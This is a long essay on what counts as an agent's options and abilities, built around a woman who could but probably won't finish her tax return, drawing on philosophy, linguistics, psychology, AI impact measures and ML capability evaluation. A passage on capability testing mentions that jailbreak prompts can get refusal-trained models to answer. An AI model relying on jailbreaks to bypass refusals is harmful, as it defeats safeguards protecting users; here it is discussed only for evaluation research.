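# What an agent could do and what it will do: defining attainable options

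## The question: a task you could do but know you will not

In the theory of choice, an option is an action or plan that counts as available to an agent at a given moment. Decision theorists rank options by how good their results are likely to be, and it is usually clear which actions count as options. The difficult cases are tasks that a person is able to do but is fairly sure she will not do. In everyday speech, she "could" do them. Formal theories of choice differ on whether such tasks count as options, and this affects what the theories recommend. The question also matters in some research on artificial intelligence, where designers try to measure a machine's side effects by what it, or the people around it, can still achieve.

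A woman's tax return is due tonight. Filing it is worth 100 units to her, and not filing it is worth 0. She has the papers, a working computer and a free evening, and she has filled in the same form before. She is physically able to finish it at home or at the library. Knowing how her evenings at home tend to go, she expects to finish with probability 0.1 if she stays there and 0.8 if she goes to the library. The time and bother of the trip to the library are worth −10 to her. Is "finish it at home" one of her options?

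The woman's 0.1 is a self-prediction, a belief about what she herself will do. If she sits down and keeps going, she will finish the return before midnight, at home as surely as at the library. On nine evenings in ten, she stops before it is done. A darts player may also have one chance in ten of hitting the bullseye, but trying harder will not help the player much.

### State, action, policy, expected value

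Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual model is a Markov decision process. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, a paper about keeping AI systems from doing damage that nobody can undo, use the standard form. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probabilities of the next state once the agent has acted, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. (Over a single evening one can ignore the discount.)

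A state is a full description of the situation as the model represents it: where the woman is, what time it is, and how much of the form she has filled in. An action is something she can choose in that state, such as working for another hour, stopping, or leaving for the library. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every state it may meet. It can include chance, with instructions such as "at home at nine, carry on with probability one half."

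An option's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. For an evening at home, that is 0.1 × 100, or 10. For the library, it is 0.8 × 100, less 10 for the trip, or 70. If she were certain to finish in either place, the expected values would be 100 for home and 90 for the library. Which place ranks higher therefore depends on whether she can choose at the outset to finish.

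In such a model, the 0.1 comes from her policy. Suppose the return takes four hours, and at the start of each hour at home she carries on with probability 0.56. She then finishes with probability 0.56⁴, or about 0.1. (At the library the hourly probability would be about 0.95.) In every hour at home, "carry on working" is one of her available actions, and taking it gets more of the form filled in. A modeller who looks for the best policy available to her will therefore discard her current one in favour of one that always carries on at home, for a value of 100.

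Another modeller might describe the same evening as one coarse step with two actions, "stay in" and "go to the library". This modeller then puts the 0.1 into the function for what happens next, alongside the chance of a power cut, and no policy is worth more than 70. The two modellers can agree entirely about how the woman will behave and still disagree about what she could do. They can't settle this by calculation, because each of them chose the set of actions before calculating anything.

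### Why the list comes before the ranking

Justis Koon's *Options Must Be External* (2020) divides an account of practical rationality into a theory of options, which identifies the candidates, and a decision theory, which ranks them. The agent ought to take the highest-ranked option. This "ought" depends on the information the agent has. Someone in Times Square who sees a man point a gun into a crowd ought to cry out, even if the man is in fact an actor and the gun a prop.

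Without a theory of options, the ranking would include things nobody can do, and curing cancer last Tuesday would rank above anything the woman might do tonight. Koon therefore keeps an ability constraint that the philosopher Brian Hedden had also imposed, under which doing something is an option for an agent only if she is able to do it.

This constraint rules out the last Tuesday example, but it doesn't settle whether finishing the tax return is an option. The woman is able to finish it at home, in the ordinary sense of "able", so the constraint doesn't exclude it. But being able to do something is only a necessary condition for its being an option, so finishing may still not be one. If the rule were tightened to allow only what the agent will in fact do, every list of options would have one entry and there would be nothing to choose. So the list must include some things the agent will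 not do, and the dispute is over which ones.

The philosophy paper *What Are Our Options?* points out that which option counts as best depends on how broadly or narrowly one construes options. Mullen (2018), in a doctoral thesis on the same problem, construes them narrowly and concludes that in a typical case your options are decisions you are certain you can make. On that view, the woman might have the option "decide to finish the return at home" but not the option "finish the return at home".

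Even a minimal definition of agency leaves a gap between being able to do the best thing and doing it. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), a paper on whether a quantum system could be an agent, requires an agent to be able to reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. It does not require the agent to succeed every time. An agent could lapse occasionally and still be reliable, but the woman lapses nine times in ten at home, so she may not meet this requirement.

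In reinforcement learning, "option" is also a technical term for a skill that takes several steps, together with conditions for when the agent may start it and when it ends. *From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing* (2026) uses the word that way for robots, software and people. The philosophers' sense of the word doesn't require several steps or any such conditions.

### Four things that can stand in the way

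A physical obstacle, a missing skill, missing knowledge or a lack of motivation can keep a person from finishing a task. These do not all affect her options in the same way.

Physical obstacles are the simplest kind. If the power fails at six and stays off until morning, finishing the return at home on her computer is no longer an option for the woman, however she feels about it. Koon discusses a case, adapted from Hedden, in which a hiker named Jane is able to ford the raging creek in front of her, while her double, in exactly the same state of mind, faces a creek she is unable to ford. Hedden takes this as a reason to give both women the same options, since otherwise neither would be in a position to know what her options are. Koon replies that if doubles must share their options, nobody ever has any, because every agent has a possible double who is about to be hit by a bus and can do nothing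 at all. Koon concludes that options depend partly on the world outside the agent's head.

A missing skill has much the same effect as a power cut, though it takes longer to fix. If the tax form were in a language the woman does not read, she could not finish it by midnight however hard she tried, because she could not learn the language in time.

Missing knowledge is a less simple case, because the person may be able to take every step the task requires. Suppose the return requires a reference number, and the letter with the number is in a drawer she could easily open but has forgotten about. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of ability. An agent has an objective ability if some strategy of hers would secure the result, whatever the other agents do. For a subjective ability, the strategy must also be among the plans she can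 actually carry out, and she must realise that she has it. The woman in this example has the objective ability but not the subjective one.

Decision theorists have their own reason to care about missing knowledge. In *What are our options? (again)*, Bob correctly suspects that a button is a light switch. He can turn on the light by pressing it, but while he is unsure, he should consider what else the button might do. Listing "turn on the light by pressing the button" as an option would leave out those other possibilities, so his option is simply to press the button.

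The woman's doubt about finishing her tax return at home differs from Bob's doubt about the light because hers is about what she herself will do. Bob is unsure what a button does, and no resolve on his part will change that. Whether sitting down at home ends in a finished return depends on what the woman does at seven, eight and nine o'clock, and at each of those hours it is up to her. This difference is a reason not to treat the cases alike and infer from her doubt that "sit down at home" is her option but "finish it at home" is not.

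So the dispute is about motivation. The power is on, the form is familiar, the reference number is on the desk, and she will probably stop anyway. (Real cases can be murkier. With a severe phobia or a deep depression it may be unclear whether a person lacks the will to do something or the ability. The woman has neither; she would just rather watch television.)

One of Koon's examples supports counting the task as an option. A man with some savings can invest them wisely, buy a dozen lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel, who cares about his health but not his finances, will interfere with his brain only if he is about to choose the woodchipper. He has a bit of a gambling problem and buys the tickets. On Koon's view, the woodchipper was never an option, because the angel would have stopped him from choosing it. Investing was an option, though his gambling problem made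 him less likely to choose it, and he deserves criticism for passing it up.

Blame seems to work the same way in the woman's case. Koon thinks it patently unfair to criticise someone for failing to do what she lacks the ability to do. It looks fair to complain tomorrow that the woman stayed in and left the return undone, but it wouldn't be fair if finishing at home were no more open to her than fording the creek is to Jane's double.

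This becomes a problem when someone has to plan around her. A friend who tells her to stay at home and finish the return is recommending the best thing she could do, but if she stays at home, she will most likely not finish it. The case of the man with the savings does not help much here, because a single decision is enough for him to invest, while she can decide at six o'clock to finish but must then keep to that decision for four hours. One can accept that investing was an option for him and still doubt that finishing at home is an option for her at six.

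According to Koon, Hedden wants the "ought" of practical rationality to guide action, to ground praise and blame, and to predict what an ideally rational agent would do. A lack of motivation matters differently for each of these roles. Her record at home is a poor excuse for not filing the return, but it is about the most useful thing she knows when deciding where to spend the evening. Her friend can't work out what she will do from a prediction about an ideally rational agent.

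### How the question came up in work on AI

An impact measure is meant to keep an AI system from causing large damage elsewhere as it does its task. Turner and colleagues, for example, imagine a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its reward badly. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out that an action can have so many effects that explicitly penalising every bad one is impractical, which is why designers want one general measure.

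Building such a measure requires some idea of what makes an effect large. Alex Turner, a graduate student at Oregon State University, addressed this in *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong written under the name TurnTrout. He asked why some things seem like really big deals to us. He answered that an event seems like a big deal to a person when it changes her belief about her attainable utility, his term for how well she can get what she wants.

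The word "can" is ambiguous in the tax return example. At six o'clock the woman might consider 100 attainable tonight because she could finish at home, or 70 because she expects that much if she goes to the library and behaves as she usually does there. Turner needed to know whether a person's sense of what is attainable tracks what she could do or what she expects to do. Reinforcement learning uses a separate value function for each. The same question applies to an AI system, because his proposed penalty is for changes in the system's ability to achieve a range of goals.

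Turner later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he was less excited than before about the ambitious version of this work, in which a very capable AI does something fairly good without changing the world too much. He thought competition would push firms to allow their systems a little more impact than their rivals did. Other researchers have continued to build on notions of what an agent can achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that Turner's method protects the AI system's own options, and proposes a constraint centred on harm to those affected. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) puts people's abilities directly into the objective, and treats human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. A designer who adopts that view has to decide whether the woman has the power to finish her return at home tonight.

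## What "can" and "could" mean in ordinary speech

If a friend asked the woman whether she could finish the return at home tonight, she would say yes. Her answer would not be a promise, or even a prediction, that she will finish it. Philosophers and linguists have long argued about what such an answer means, and their accounts differ on whether a lack of motivation could make it false.

### General and specific ability

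A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball can serve. In a weaker sense, she can also serve when she is miles from any court and has no racquet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses this example to distinguish specific ability, which she has only in the first case, from general ability, which she has in both.

According to *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023), the philosopher J. L. Austin thought that "he can" sometimes means only that a man has the ability, sometimes only that he has the chance, and sometimes that he has both here and now. A spectator who says that a poor player could have smashed that lob, if he'd been any good at the smash, is talking only about the chance. The difference matters for blame. Kittle repeats a case in which Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair and watches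 a child drown. Ben has the general ability to swim, but nobody would hold him responsible for failing to save the child.

The woman with the tax return seems to have both ability and opportunity. If the power failed, she would keep the general ability but lose the specific one. It is less clear whether specific ability also requires being in the mood. A tennis player who stands on the service line but doesn't feel like serving still seems to be in a position to serve.

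Philosophers also disagree about which kind of ability is more basic. Some define specific ability as general ability plus an opportunity. Others hold that having a general ability means having the specific ability across a suitable range of circumstances, so they must say which circumstances count. The choice matters for the woman, who finishes on most evenings at the library but on few at home.

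### "Can" as compatibility with the facts

The standard account of "can" in linguistics comes from Angelika Kratzer. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) presents it in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. The conversation supplies a set of facts that the speakers hold fixed and a ranking of the worlds in which those facts hold. "S can do A" is true if S does A in at least one of the top-ranked worlds. Ignoring the ranking, it is true if S's doing A is compatible with those facts. "You can park here" is about permission when the facts concern the law, while "can" is about what someone's circumstances allow when the facts concern her body and surroundings.

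In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, the philosopher David Lewis (1976) gave an example of how what someone can do depends on which facts we hold fixed. Lewis can speak Finnish and an ape can't, because he has the right sort of larynx and nervous system. But in another sense Lewis can't speak Finnish either, because he never learned it. Both claims about Lewis are true, because we hold only his anatomy fixed in the first and also hold his lack of training fixed in the second. The same distinction helps with a puzzle about a time traveller who goes back with a gun to kill his own grandfather. The traveller can do it given the gun and a clear shot, but not given that the grandfather lived to have children.

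In *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, Garrett (2026) objects that the Finnish example fails if "compatible" means logically compatible. There is no contradiction in a man speaking a language he has never learned, so on that reading the untrained Lewis can speak Finnish. One could answer by also holding fixed some general truths about how people learn languages. This seems right, but it makes the list of fixed facts longer and vaguer than Lewis's example suggests.

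When the woman says "I could do it tonight", she holds fixed her skill, her papers, the computer and the hours left before midnight. If her friend tells her that the power will be off until morning, she has to withdraw the claim. If her friend says "but you never feel like it", she can agree and stand by what she said, so she was not holding fixed how she will feel at nine o'clock or whether she will stop. If speakers always held facts like these fixed, nobody could do anything except what they actually do.

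Speakers do sometimes hold their plans fixed, though. In an example from Mandelkern and colleagues, Ann invites John to dinner, and he replies that he isn't able to go because he is going to a movie. He is going by himself, simply because he wants to see it. His reply sounds true. But Ann can answer that of course he is able to come, since he need only skip the movie, and that sounds true as well. In the same way, the woman might tell her friend that she can't do the return tonight because there is something on television, and her friend could give Ann's answer. (Psychologists have also run experiments on which actions people judge possible.)

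A more serious problem for Kratzer's account is that too many things are compatible with the facts. Susie, a small child who has never got a dart to stick in the board, says she can hit a bullseye on this throw. Nothing about her body or the room rules out a bullseye, so on Kratzer's account she can hit one. Most people would say only that it could happen. It doesn't help to consider only the worlds in which things go normally, because people are able to do very abnormal things. Susie is able to say "The world is everything that is the case" right now, though small children hardly ever do.

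According to *Ability and Possibility*, many of the account's problems arise because it treats even an accidental success as proof of ability. The woman's finishing the return is compatible with the facts, but so is her winning the lottery if she has a ticket. An account of ability has to separate what is up to her from what would be luck.

### The conditional analysis

An older idea ties ability to the will. David Hume thought that a person has liberty if she moves when she chooses to move and stays at rest when she chooses to stay, and that everyone who isn't a prisoner in chains has it. G. E. Moore gave the idea a more exact form in 1912:

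*S can do A if and only if, if S were to choose to do A, S would do A.*

According to Kittle, Moore meant this analysis only for the specific abilities that matter to free will. Later philosophers extended it to abilities in general. Many also replaced "choose" with "try", because people do some things without first choosing to, and because a person can fail to do something she is able to do even when she chooses to do it.

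The analysis handles Susie's case well. She would say the sentence if she tried to, but it isn't clearly true that she would hit the bullseye if she tried.

Whether the conditional is true of the woman depends on what counts as trying. If she tries by sitting down at six fully intending to finish, she will usually fail, and the conditional looks false. Kittle quotes a more demanding notion from the philosopher O'Shaughnessy, on which trying means intentionally doing whatever one thinks is needed. By that standard, she has stopped trying if she gets up at eight with half the form blank. She would have finished if she had kept trying, so the conditional looks true. "Choose" is ambiguous in the same way, since choosing might take one decision at six or a new one every hour.

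Austin attacked the analysis in his lecture "Ifs and Cans" with an example that Mandelkern and colleagues adapt. Jones, a skilled golfer, tries an easy shot onto the green and misses. It is therefore false that he would have made the shot if he had tried, yet it still seems true that he was able to make it. If so, a person can be able to do something even when it is false that they would do it if they tried.

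A defender can reply that Jones had the general ability to make such shots and lacked only the specific ability to make that one. But then nobody who tries and fails ever had the specific ability, and it becomes hard to tell specific ability from success. The philosopher Jaster's view avoids this problem. In the simplified version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. Jones can therefore miss one shot and still have the ability. Given her record at home, the woman may well lack the ability to finish there, unless evenings when she drops the intention at eight don't count as evenings when she intends to finish.

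### The red candy

In 1968 Keith Lehrer described a case in which the conditional is true but the ability seems missing. Someone offers him a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he had chosen to take one, he would have taken one. But he doesn't choose to, and without choosing he is unable to touch one.

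Later writers call the man Larry and usually speak of trying instead of choosing. Kittle's version of the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If Larry tried to take a red candy, he would take one.
2. Because of his aversion, Larry is unable to try to take one.
3. Larry can take one only by trying to.
4. So Larry is unable to take one.

On the conditional analysis, the opening premise is enough to make Larry able to take a candy, so if the rest of the argument is right, the analysis is false. No one like Larry has to exist, because an "if and only if" that is meant to say what ability is must hold in every possible case. Lehrer needs only a description free of contradiction.

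In a similar case, Len is in a coma. If he tried to take a walk, he would have to be awake, and so he would walk. Supposing that Len tries means supposing away his coma, just as supposing that Larry tries means supposing away his phobia. The conditional therefore can't account for an obstacle that stops the person from trying.

Someone who wants to keep the conditional analysis could deny the opening premise that Larry would take the candy if he tried. Mandelkern and colleagues are not entirely convinced of it themselves, because of his phobia. One could also distinguish psychological from non-psychological ability and say that Larry lacks only the psychological kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this approach in the work of the philosopher Albritton, but replies that the ordinary notion of ability seems to involve both kinds. Donald Davidson proposed replacing trying with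 suitable desires and beliefs, but this doesn't help because Larry cannot have the desire.

Lehrer's argument does not apply to the woman. It depends on the premise that Larry is unable to try, but she can try, because she can sit down and start on the form. Larry's case gives good reason to think that a psychological obstacle can take away an ability, but it leaves open whether ordinary reluctance to do paperwork is such an obstacle.

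### The repair

Roderick Chisholm, who had raised much the same objection as Lehrer, added a condition to the analysis. In Kittle's account, something is directly in a person's power only if there is no sufficient cause of their not undertaking it. This gives the intuitive answer for Larry if his aversion is such a cause. But if determinism is true, earlier events settle everything that happens later, so there is a sufficient cause whenever a person doesn't undertake something, and nobody has the power to do what they never attempt.

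Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan keep the conditional and add a set of actions. On their "act conditional analysis":

*S can do A if and only if there is some action B, practically available to S, such that if S tried to do B, S would do A.*

B, the action the person tries, can be A itself or a different action. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, although if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and breathe abnormally. If he tried to work on a paper, he would breathe normally, so he counts as able to do it. Suppose Jones missed the green because he aimed left of a tree and a gust of wind caught the ball. If aiming right was available to him and would have worked, he was able to make the shot.

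In Larry's case, the repair works by leaving "take a candy" out of the set. If his phobia is so strong that the speakers can't seriously consider that he might try, they may not treat taking a candy as practically available to him. Then nothing in the set would lead to his taking one, so "Larry can take a candy" is false, even if he would take one if he tried.

Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that for an action to be practically available, it typically has to be something the person could reasonably decide on, given the goal in question, and that she has to know it is a way to reach that goal. They imagine Lizzie in a rapidly descending plane with a hundred buttons on the console. One turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. Lizzie is able to press any of them. But if the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, she shouldn't answer "I can!", because she doesn't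 know which button to press.

The knowledge requirement explains Lizzie's case but not Larry's, since he knows how to take a candy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mandelkern and colleagues don't claim to explain what makes choosing a candy available to most people but not to him. Availability looks much like ability under another name. Kittle argues that the repaired analysis still faces Lehrer's objection.

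Kearl and Wallace (2024) argue in *Agentive modals and agentive modality* that the best recent accounts take for granted an ability to perform basic actions. They think this is acceptable in a theory of what sentences with "can" mean, but not in an explanation of what ability is.

As a theory of meaning, the repair fits the tax return example rather well. When the friend says "you could finish it here tonight", she treats finishing as available, and what she says seems true. Later, when they are deciding where the woman should spend the evening, the friend might say "you can't get it done here, you know you can't", and that can seem true too. By then the friend has stopped treating "finish it at home" as worth considering, though the woman hasn't changed.

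### When low motivation amounts to inability

Even if speakers can treat an action as either available or unavailable, the choice may matter a great deal, especially when they are deciding whether to blame someone. Estlund (2011) argues in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* that being unable to bring yourself to do something does not entail being unable to do it. He proposes that a person can do exactly those things she would tend to succeed at if she kept trying. On this definition, nobody is able to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck in a single draw, although it might happen. The woman, however, is able to finish her return at home. The evenings when she stops at eight don't count against this, because she gave up.

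Estlund's main argument for distinguishing between being unable to do something and being unable to bring oneself to do it concerns duty. Bill dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road because it is easier than wrapping it and putting it out by the curb. He is so selfish that he can't bring himself to stop, though he has no phobia or compulsion and wishes he had more willpower. If nobody has a duty to do what she can't do, and Bill's being unable to bring himself to stop meant that he couldn't stop, then he would have no duty to stop. That is hard to believe, so Estlund concludes that Bill can stop. He adds that the same would be true if everyone were like Bill, because an excuse that fails for one person still fails when everyone has it.

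This is a strong argument if one accepts that "ought" implies "can". Estlund grants that principle for the sake of argument, and someone who rejects it could hold that Bill is to blame even though he is unable to stop.

Estlund sets aside addictions, phobias and compulsions as "clinical" cases and allows that some of them may remove a duty. But his definition of ability makes no exception for them. If Larry tried to take a candy and didn't give up, he would presumably tend to succeed, so by the definition he is able to take one, which is Lehrer's problem again. Estlund could reply that a phobia removes a duty without removing the ability.

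One rough way to tell laziness from a phobia is to ask whether a reward would change what the person does. Estlund notes that threats and incentives can often overcome what looks like a motivational incapacity. The woman would presumably finish the return by ten for a large enough sum, whereas nothing could induce Larry to take a candy.

Addiction is harder to classify. A smoker may get through a ten-hour flight without a cigarette, and may turn down any particular cigarette if enough depends on it, yet fail every January to give up for the year. She seems able to refuse each cigarette but may not be able to keep refusing for a whole year. The woman's evening is a little like this, because she has to keep going for four hours. The reward test also has a weakness, since someone could accept that a person would do something for the reward and still doubt whether she is able to do it without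 one.

In *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice*, the political philosopher David Wiens starts from Estlund's own analysis of ability and argues that a lack of motivation can limit what justice demands of a person if she makes a good-faith effort to overcome it. Suppose the woman locks the television in a cupboard, asks her friend to ring every hour, and stops at eight anyway. It seems a little harsh to group her with Bill. Wiens concludes that the demands of justice depend on what people are sufficiently likely to be motivated to do.

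In his reply, Estlund allows that people who would give up on doing something "can't bring themselves" to do it, but he treats this as an idiom and denies that it makes them unable. He also thinks his opponents themselves assume a conditional account of ability. According to *Rejoinder to Estlund* (Wiens 2016), Estlund takes them to believe that being unable to do something consists in failing at it despite trying. If so, much of the disagreement is about whether giving up counts as failing.

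Other critics doubt that motivation is as separate from ability as Estlund needs it to be. In the blog post *Ought and Can; Can't vs Won't*, Jason Brennan suggests that many people may be unable to be willing to do certain things, much as some people can't control a compulsion. *Which Limitations Block Requirements?* points out that Estlund treats cognitive limitations differently from motivational ones, and argues that there is no principled way to tell them apart. If the woman's attention drifts from the form after an hour, for example, one could call that either a limit of her mind or a lack of interest.

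### What "trying" means for a machine-learning model

Developers and regulators want to know what AI models are able to do. Test results can mislead them, since a model may fail a test despite having the relevant capability or pass without having it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply a conditional analysis. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task were it to "try". Their analysis concerns general ability and doesn't assume that models are agents.

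They begin with the view, which they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do a task if it reliably does so under some set of background conditions. These include the wording of the prompt and the method for picking each word of the answer. As with Susie's bullseye, the problem is that a model can succeed by accident. If a user tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. A more realistic example is GPT-4, which had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects, so its correct answers on that dataset were poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

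In Harding and Sharadin's sense, a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. This doesn't require a will or a desire. They propose a behavioural test, in which the tester changes the input and checks the output. The output should change if the difference matters to the task, and stay the same if it doesn't. A model that is adding 23 and 34 gives a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model instructed to output 57 still gives 57 for 24 + 34, so it wasn't trying to add. Trying doesn't guarantee success, since a model can pass this test and still get its sums wrong.

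An evaluator using Harding and Sharadin's method asks the model many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the answers on which the model wasn't trying, and checks how many of the rest are right. If the model reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. The test doesn't suit every task. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators will sometimes have to look inside the model.

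The method makes a difference for models trained to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is not directed at the task, so the evaluator would discard it instead of marking it as a failure. Harding and Sharadin point out that "jailbreak" prompts can get such models to answer. In their view, these prompts change how testers draw out the capability but not the capability itself.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, without requiring that the model try. It discounts isolated failures, which may come from ambiguous wording or an error in reading the model's answer. But a model that refused every item in a group would fail consistently, and this definition alone would make it hard to distinguish from a model that lacked the skill to do the task.

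Harding and Sharadin's own definition has trouble with models that never try, much as Moore's did with Larry. If a model never tries to do a task under some set of conditions, it is trivially true that it succeeds whenever it tries, so the definition, read literally, would count the model as having the capability. Harding and Sharadin do warn against claims about ability where a model tries on only a very narrow range of questions, and they suggest that in such cases evaluators might set standards for the model's internal states as well as its answers.

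## How people judge what they could do and predict what they will do

The accounts of "can" and "could" above rest mostly on what sounds true to philosophers and linguists. Psychologists have put similar questions to other people, including small children. Other studies compare what people predict they will do with what they then do. Both kinds of research are relevant to the woman's position at six o'clock. If thinking that she could finish at home tends to raise her estimate of the chance that she will, she is unusually clear-sighted to put it at 0.1.

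### Can someone act against a desire?

Kushnir, Gopnik and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Intuitions about Free Will between Ages Four and Six*, questioned children in Berkeley, California. Four-year-olds said that Mary, who was standing on a stool, could choose to step off it but could not choose to step off and float in the air. They also treated missing knowledge as an obstacle. Children who couldn't see what an experimenter was drawing said they could not have chosen to draw the same picture, while children who could see it said they could have.

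The children were less sure that people can act against their desires. Kushnir and colleagues asked them whether a person could choose to leave a tasty cookie alone, or to eat a disgusting cracker. Six-year-olds were more likely than four-year-olds to say yes.

In *How Universal Are Free Will Beliefs?*, Wente, Bridgers and colleagues (2016) repeated these questions about desires with 67 four- and six-year-olds at a preschool in Beijing and compared their answers with those of the Berkeley children. About half of the Beijing children answered questions about a doll called Nini, and the rest answered about themselves. For example, a child who had picked ice cream as her favourite food saw a drawing of some and heard that her mother didn't mind whether she ate it. The experimenter then asked whether she had to eat the ice cream because she liked it, or could choose not to. Other questions asked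 whether the child could choose to do something unappealing, such as eating broccoli or looking under a frightening bed.

Each child answered two questions of each kind and got a point for each "could choose" answer, so guessing would average 1 out of 2. Children in the two countries did not differ on the questions about doing something unappealing, where six-year-olds averaged 1.35 and four-year-olds 1.00. They did differ on the questions about holding back from something appealing, where the Berkeley children averaged 1.15 and the Beijing children 0.46. Age mattered on these questions too. Six-year-olds averaged 1.11 and four-year-olds 0.50, which means the four-year-olds said three times out of four that someone who wants the cake has to eat it.

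Wente and colleagues tested whether the translation had caused the low scores in Beijing by asking 29 more children there about easy actions that didn't conflict with any desire, such as sitting in a chair. These children gave the "could choose" answer 3.83 times out of 4 on average, so they were not generally reluctant to use the phrase.

The children's reasons are more relevant here than their scores. When a child said that Nini could choose to eat the yucky soup, the experimenter asked why. About three quarters of the time, the child changed the story, suggesting for example that Nini was curious or the soup was healthy. Children appealed to a power to choose regardless of what one wants in only 22 of the 153 "could choose" answers in Berkeley and 4 of the 111 in Beijing, as when one child said, "you can choose even if you don't want to."

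Most of these children therefore seem to have meant something like "she could if she wanted to", which is close to the conditional analysis. The woman's claim about her tax return is stronger: she could carry on even without wanting to. Few of the children said anything like that. Adults might still mean it, since Wente and colleagues tested no adults and point out that they don't know how adults in the two countries would answer.

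The comparison between countries counts somewhat against the idea that children learn they can resist a desire by noticing themselves doing it. Chinese children did better than American children on earlier tests of self-control, yet the Beijing children were less willing to say that anyone could hold back. But the earlier tests involved different children, and none required a child to wait for a treat. With only one preschool in Beijing and one sample from Berkeley, it is also hard to say how much of the difference is due to country.

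### Hurried judgments of what is possible

Adults who have time to think rarely make the four-year-olds' mistake, but they make a similar one under time pressure. In Phillips and Cushman's *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (2017), participants read short stories about someone with a problem, such as a man whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether various solutions were possible. According to Phillips's summary for general readers, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (TheScienceBreaker), half of the participants had 1.5 seconds for each answer and the other half had no time limit. Both groups judged the same 144 solutions, of which some were ordinary (take a taxi), some physically impossible (levitate to the airport), some immoral (hijack a car) and some irrational (sell the car in exchange for a lift).

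Time pressure made no real difference to the ordinary solutions, which both groups judged possible. Hurried people said that an immoral or irrational solution was impossible almost 40% of the time, while people with unlimited time rarely did.

One worry is that hurried people answer a different question from the one on the screen. With a second and a half to decide whether the man could hijack a car, someone may react to whether he should. This is more plausible than random guessing, which would have spoiled the answers about taxis as well. A second result from the 2017 research, recounted in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, fits this worry fairly well. When people had to judge quickly what someone "could", "might" or "may" do, their answers all moved closer to their judgments of what he "ought" to do.

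Phillips prefers to explain the error as a by-product of a useful shortcut. A person whose car has broken down could consider infinitely many actions, nearly all of them useless. Someone who thinks only of actions that would work and would be worth doing will find a taxi sooner than someone who considers every action and rejects the bad ones, such as hijacking. On this explanation, hurried answers show which actions come to mind as candidates, while slow answers show what people believe is possible after reflection.

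The effect seems reliable. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, reproduced it in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect data. The effect varied with how immoral the action was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They also expected it to change in stories about war, where killing enemy fighters is permissible, but the war setting did not affect it as they predicted.

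The experiments in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* used a larger set of 240 actions and a time limit of 1.55 seconds. In one of the twelve stories, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and realises just before serving it that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. She might serve ice cream instead, say that the cake is nut-free, postpone the party for a month, or happen to discover a nut-free cake in the house. The main group of 584 people answered one of five moral questions about every action, such as whether it was acceptable or whether Emily should do it.

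For each action, the researchers calculated the share of people who answered yes to each question, then measured how strongly the shares for each pair of questions were correlated. Across the immoral actions, the average correlation was 0.23 when people took their time and 0.83 when they hurried. People who reflect can think an action is acceptable without thinking anyone should do it, but hurried people largely stop making that distinction. Another 192 people judged whether the same actions were possible, and their quick judgments of possibility closely matched the quick judgments of what was permissible.

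It is unclear whether people judging quickly would say the woman could finish her tax return at home. According to the same research, people's first impressions of what is possible tend to leave out improbable, immoral and irrational actions. Finishing at home is improbable given her record, but it is also sensible and not at all strange. The actions in the stories fall into five categories (ordinary, improbable, irrational, immoral and impossible), none of which is for an easy, worthwhile task that the person probably won't bother to finish.

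### One's own future and other people's

Pronin and Kugler (2010), in *People believe they have more free will than others*, studied how people compare their own lives with their peers'. In the first of four experiments, participants thought their own pasts and futures were harder to predict in advance than their peers'. In the next two, they thought more paths were open in their own futures than in their peers'. In the last, they saw their own future behaviour as driven more by intentions and desires, and less by things like personality and history, than their peers' behaviour.

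Some of this might be self-flattery, since people like to think of themselves as free. But Pronin and Kugler found that people saw more bad paths ahead for themselves than for other people, as well as more good ones, so it can't all be wishful thinking about how life will turn out. We also can't tell from the comparison which of the two judgments is wrong. People's futures can't be more open than average on average, but people may be underrating everyone else's possibilities rather than overrating their own.

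Children showed the opposite pattern. When Wente and colleagues asked about doing something unappealing, children averaged 1.43 out of 2 for the doll and 0.91 for themselves. The two results may not conflict, because a child picturing her least favourite food has a vivid obstacle in mind, while an adult asked how many ways her life might go has no particular one. The woman's question about tonight is perhaps more like the child's, because she knows what it is like to sit with the form at eight o'clock.

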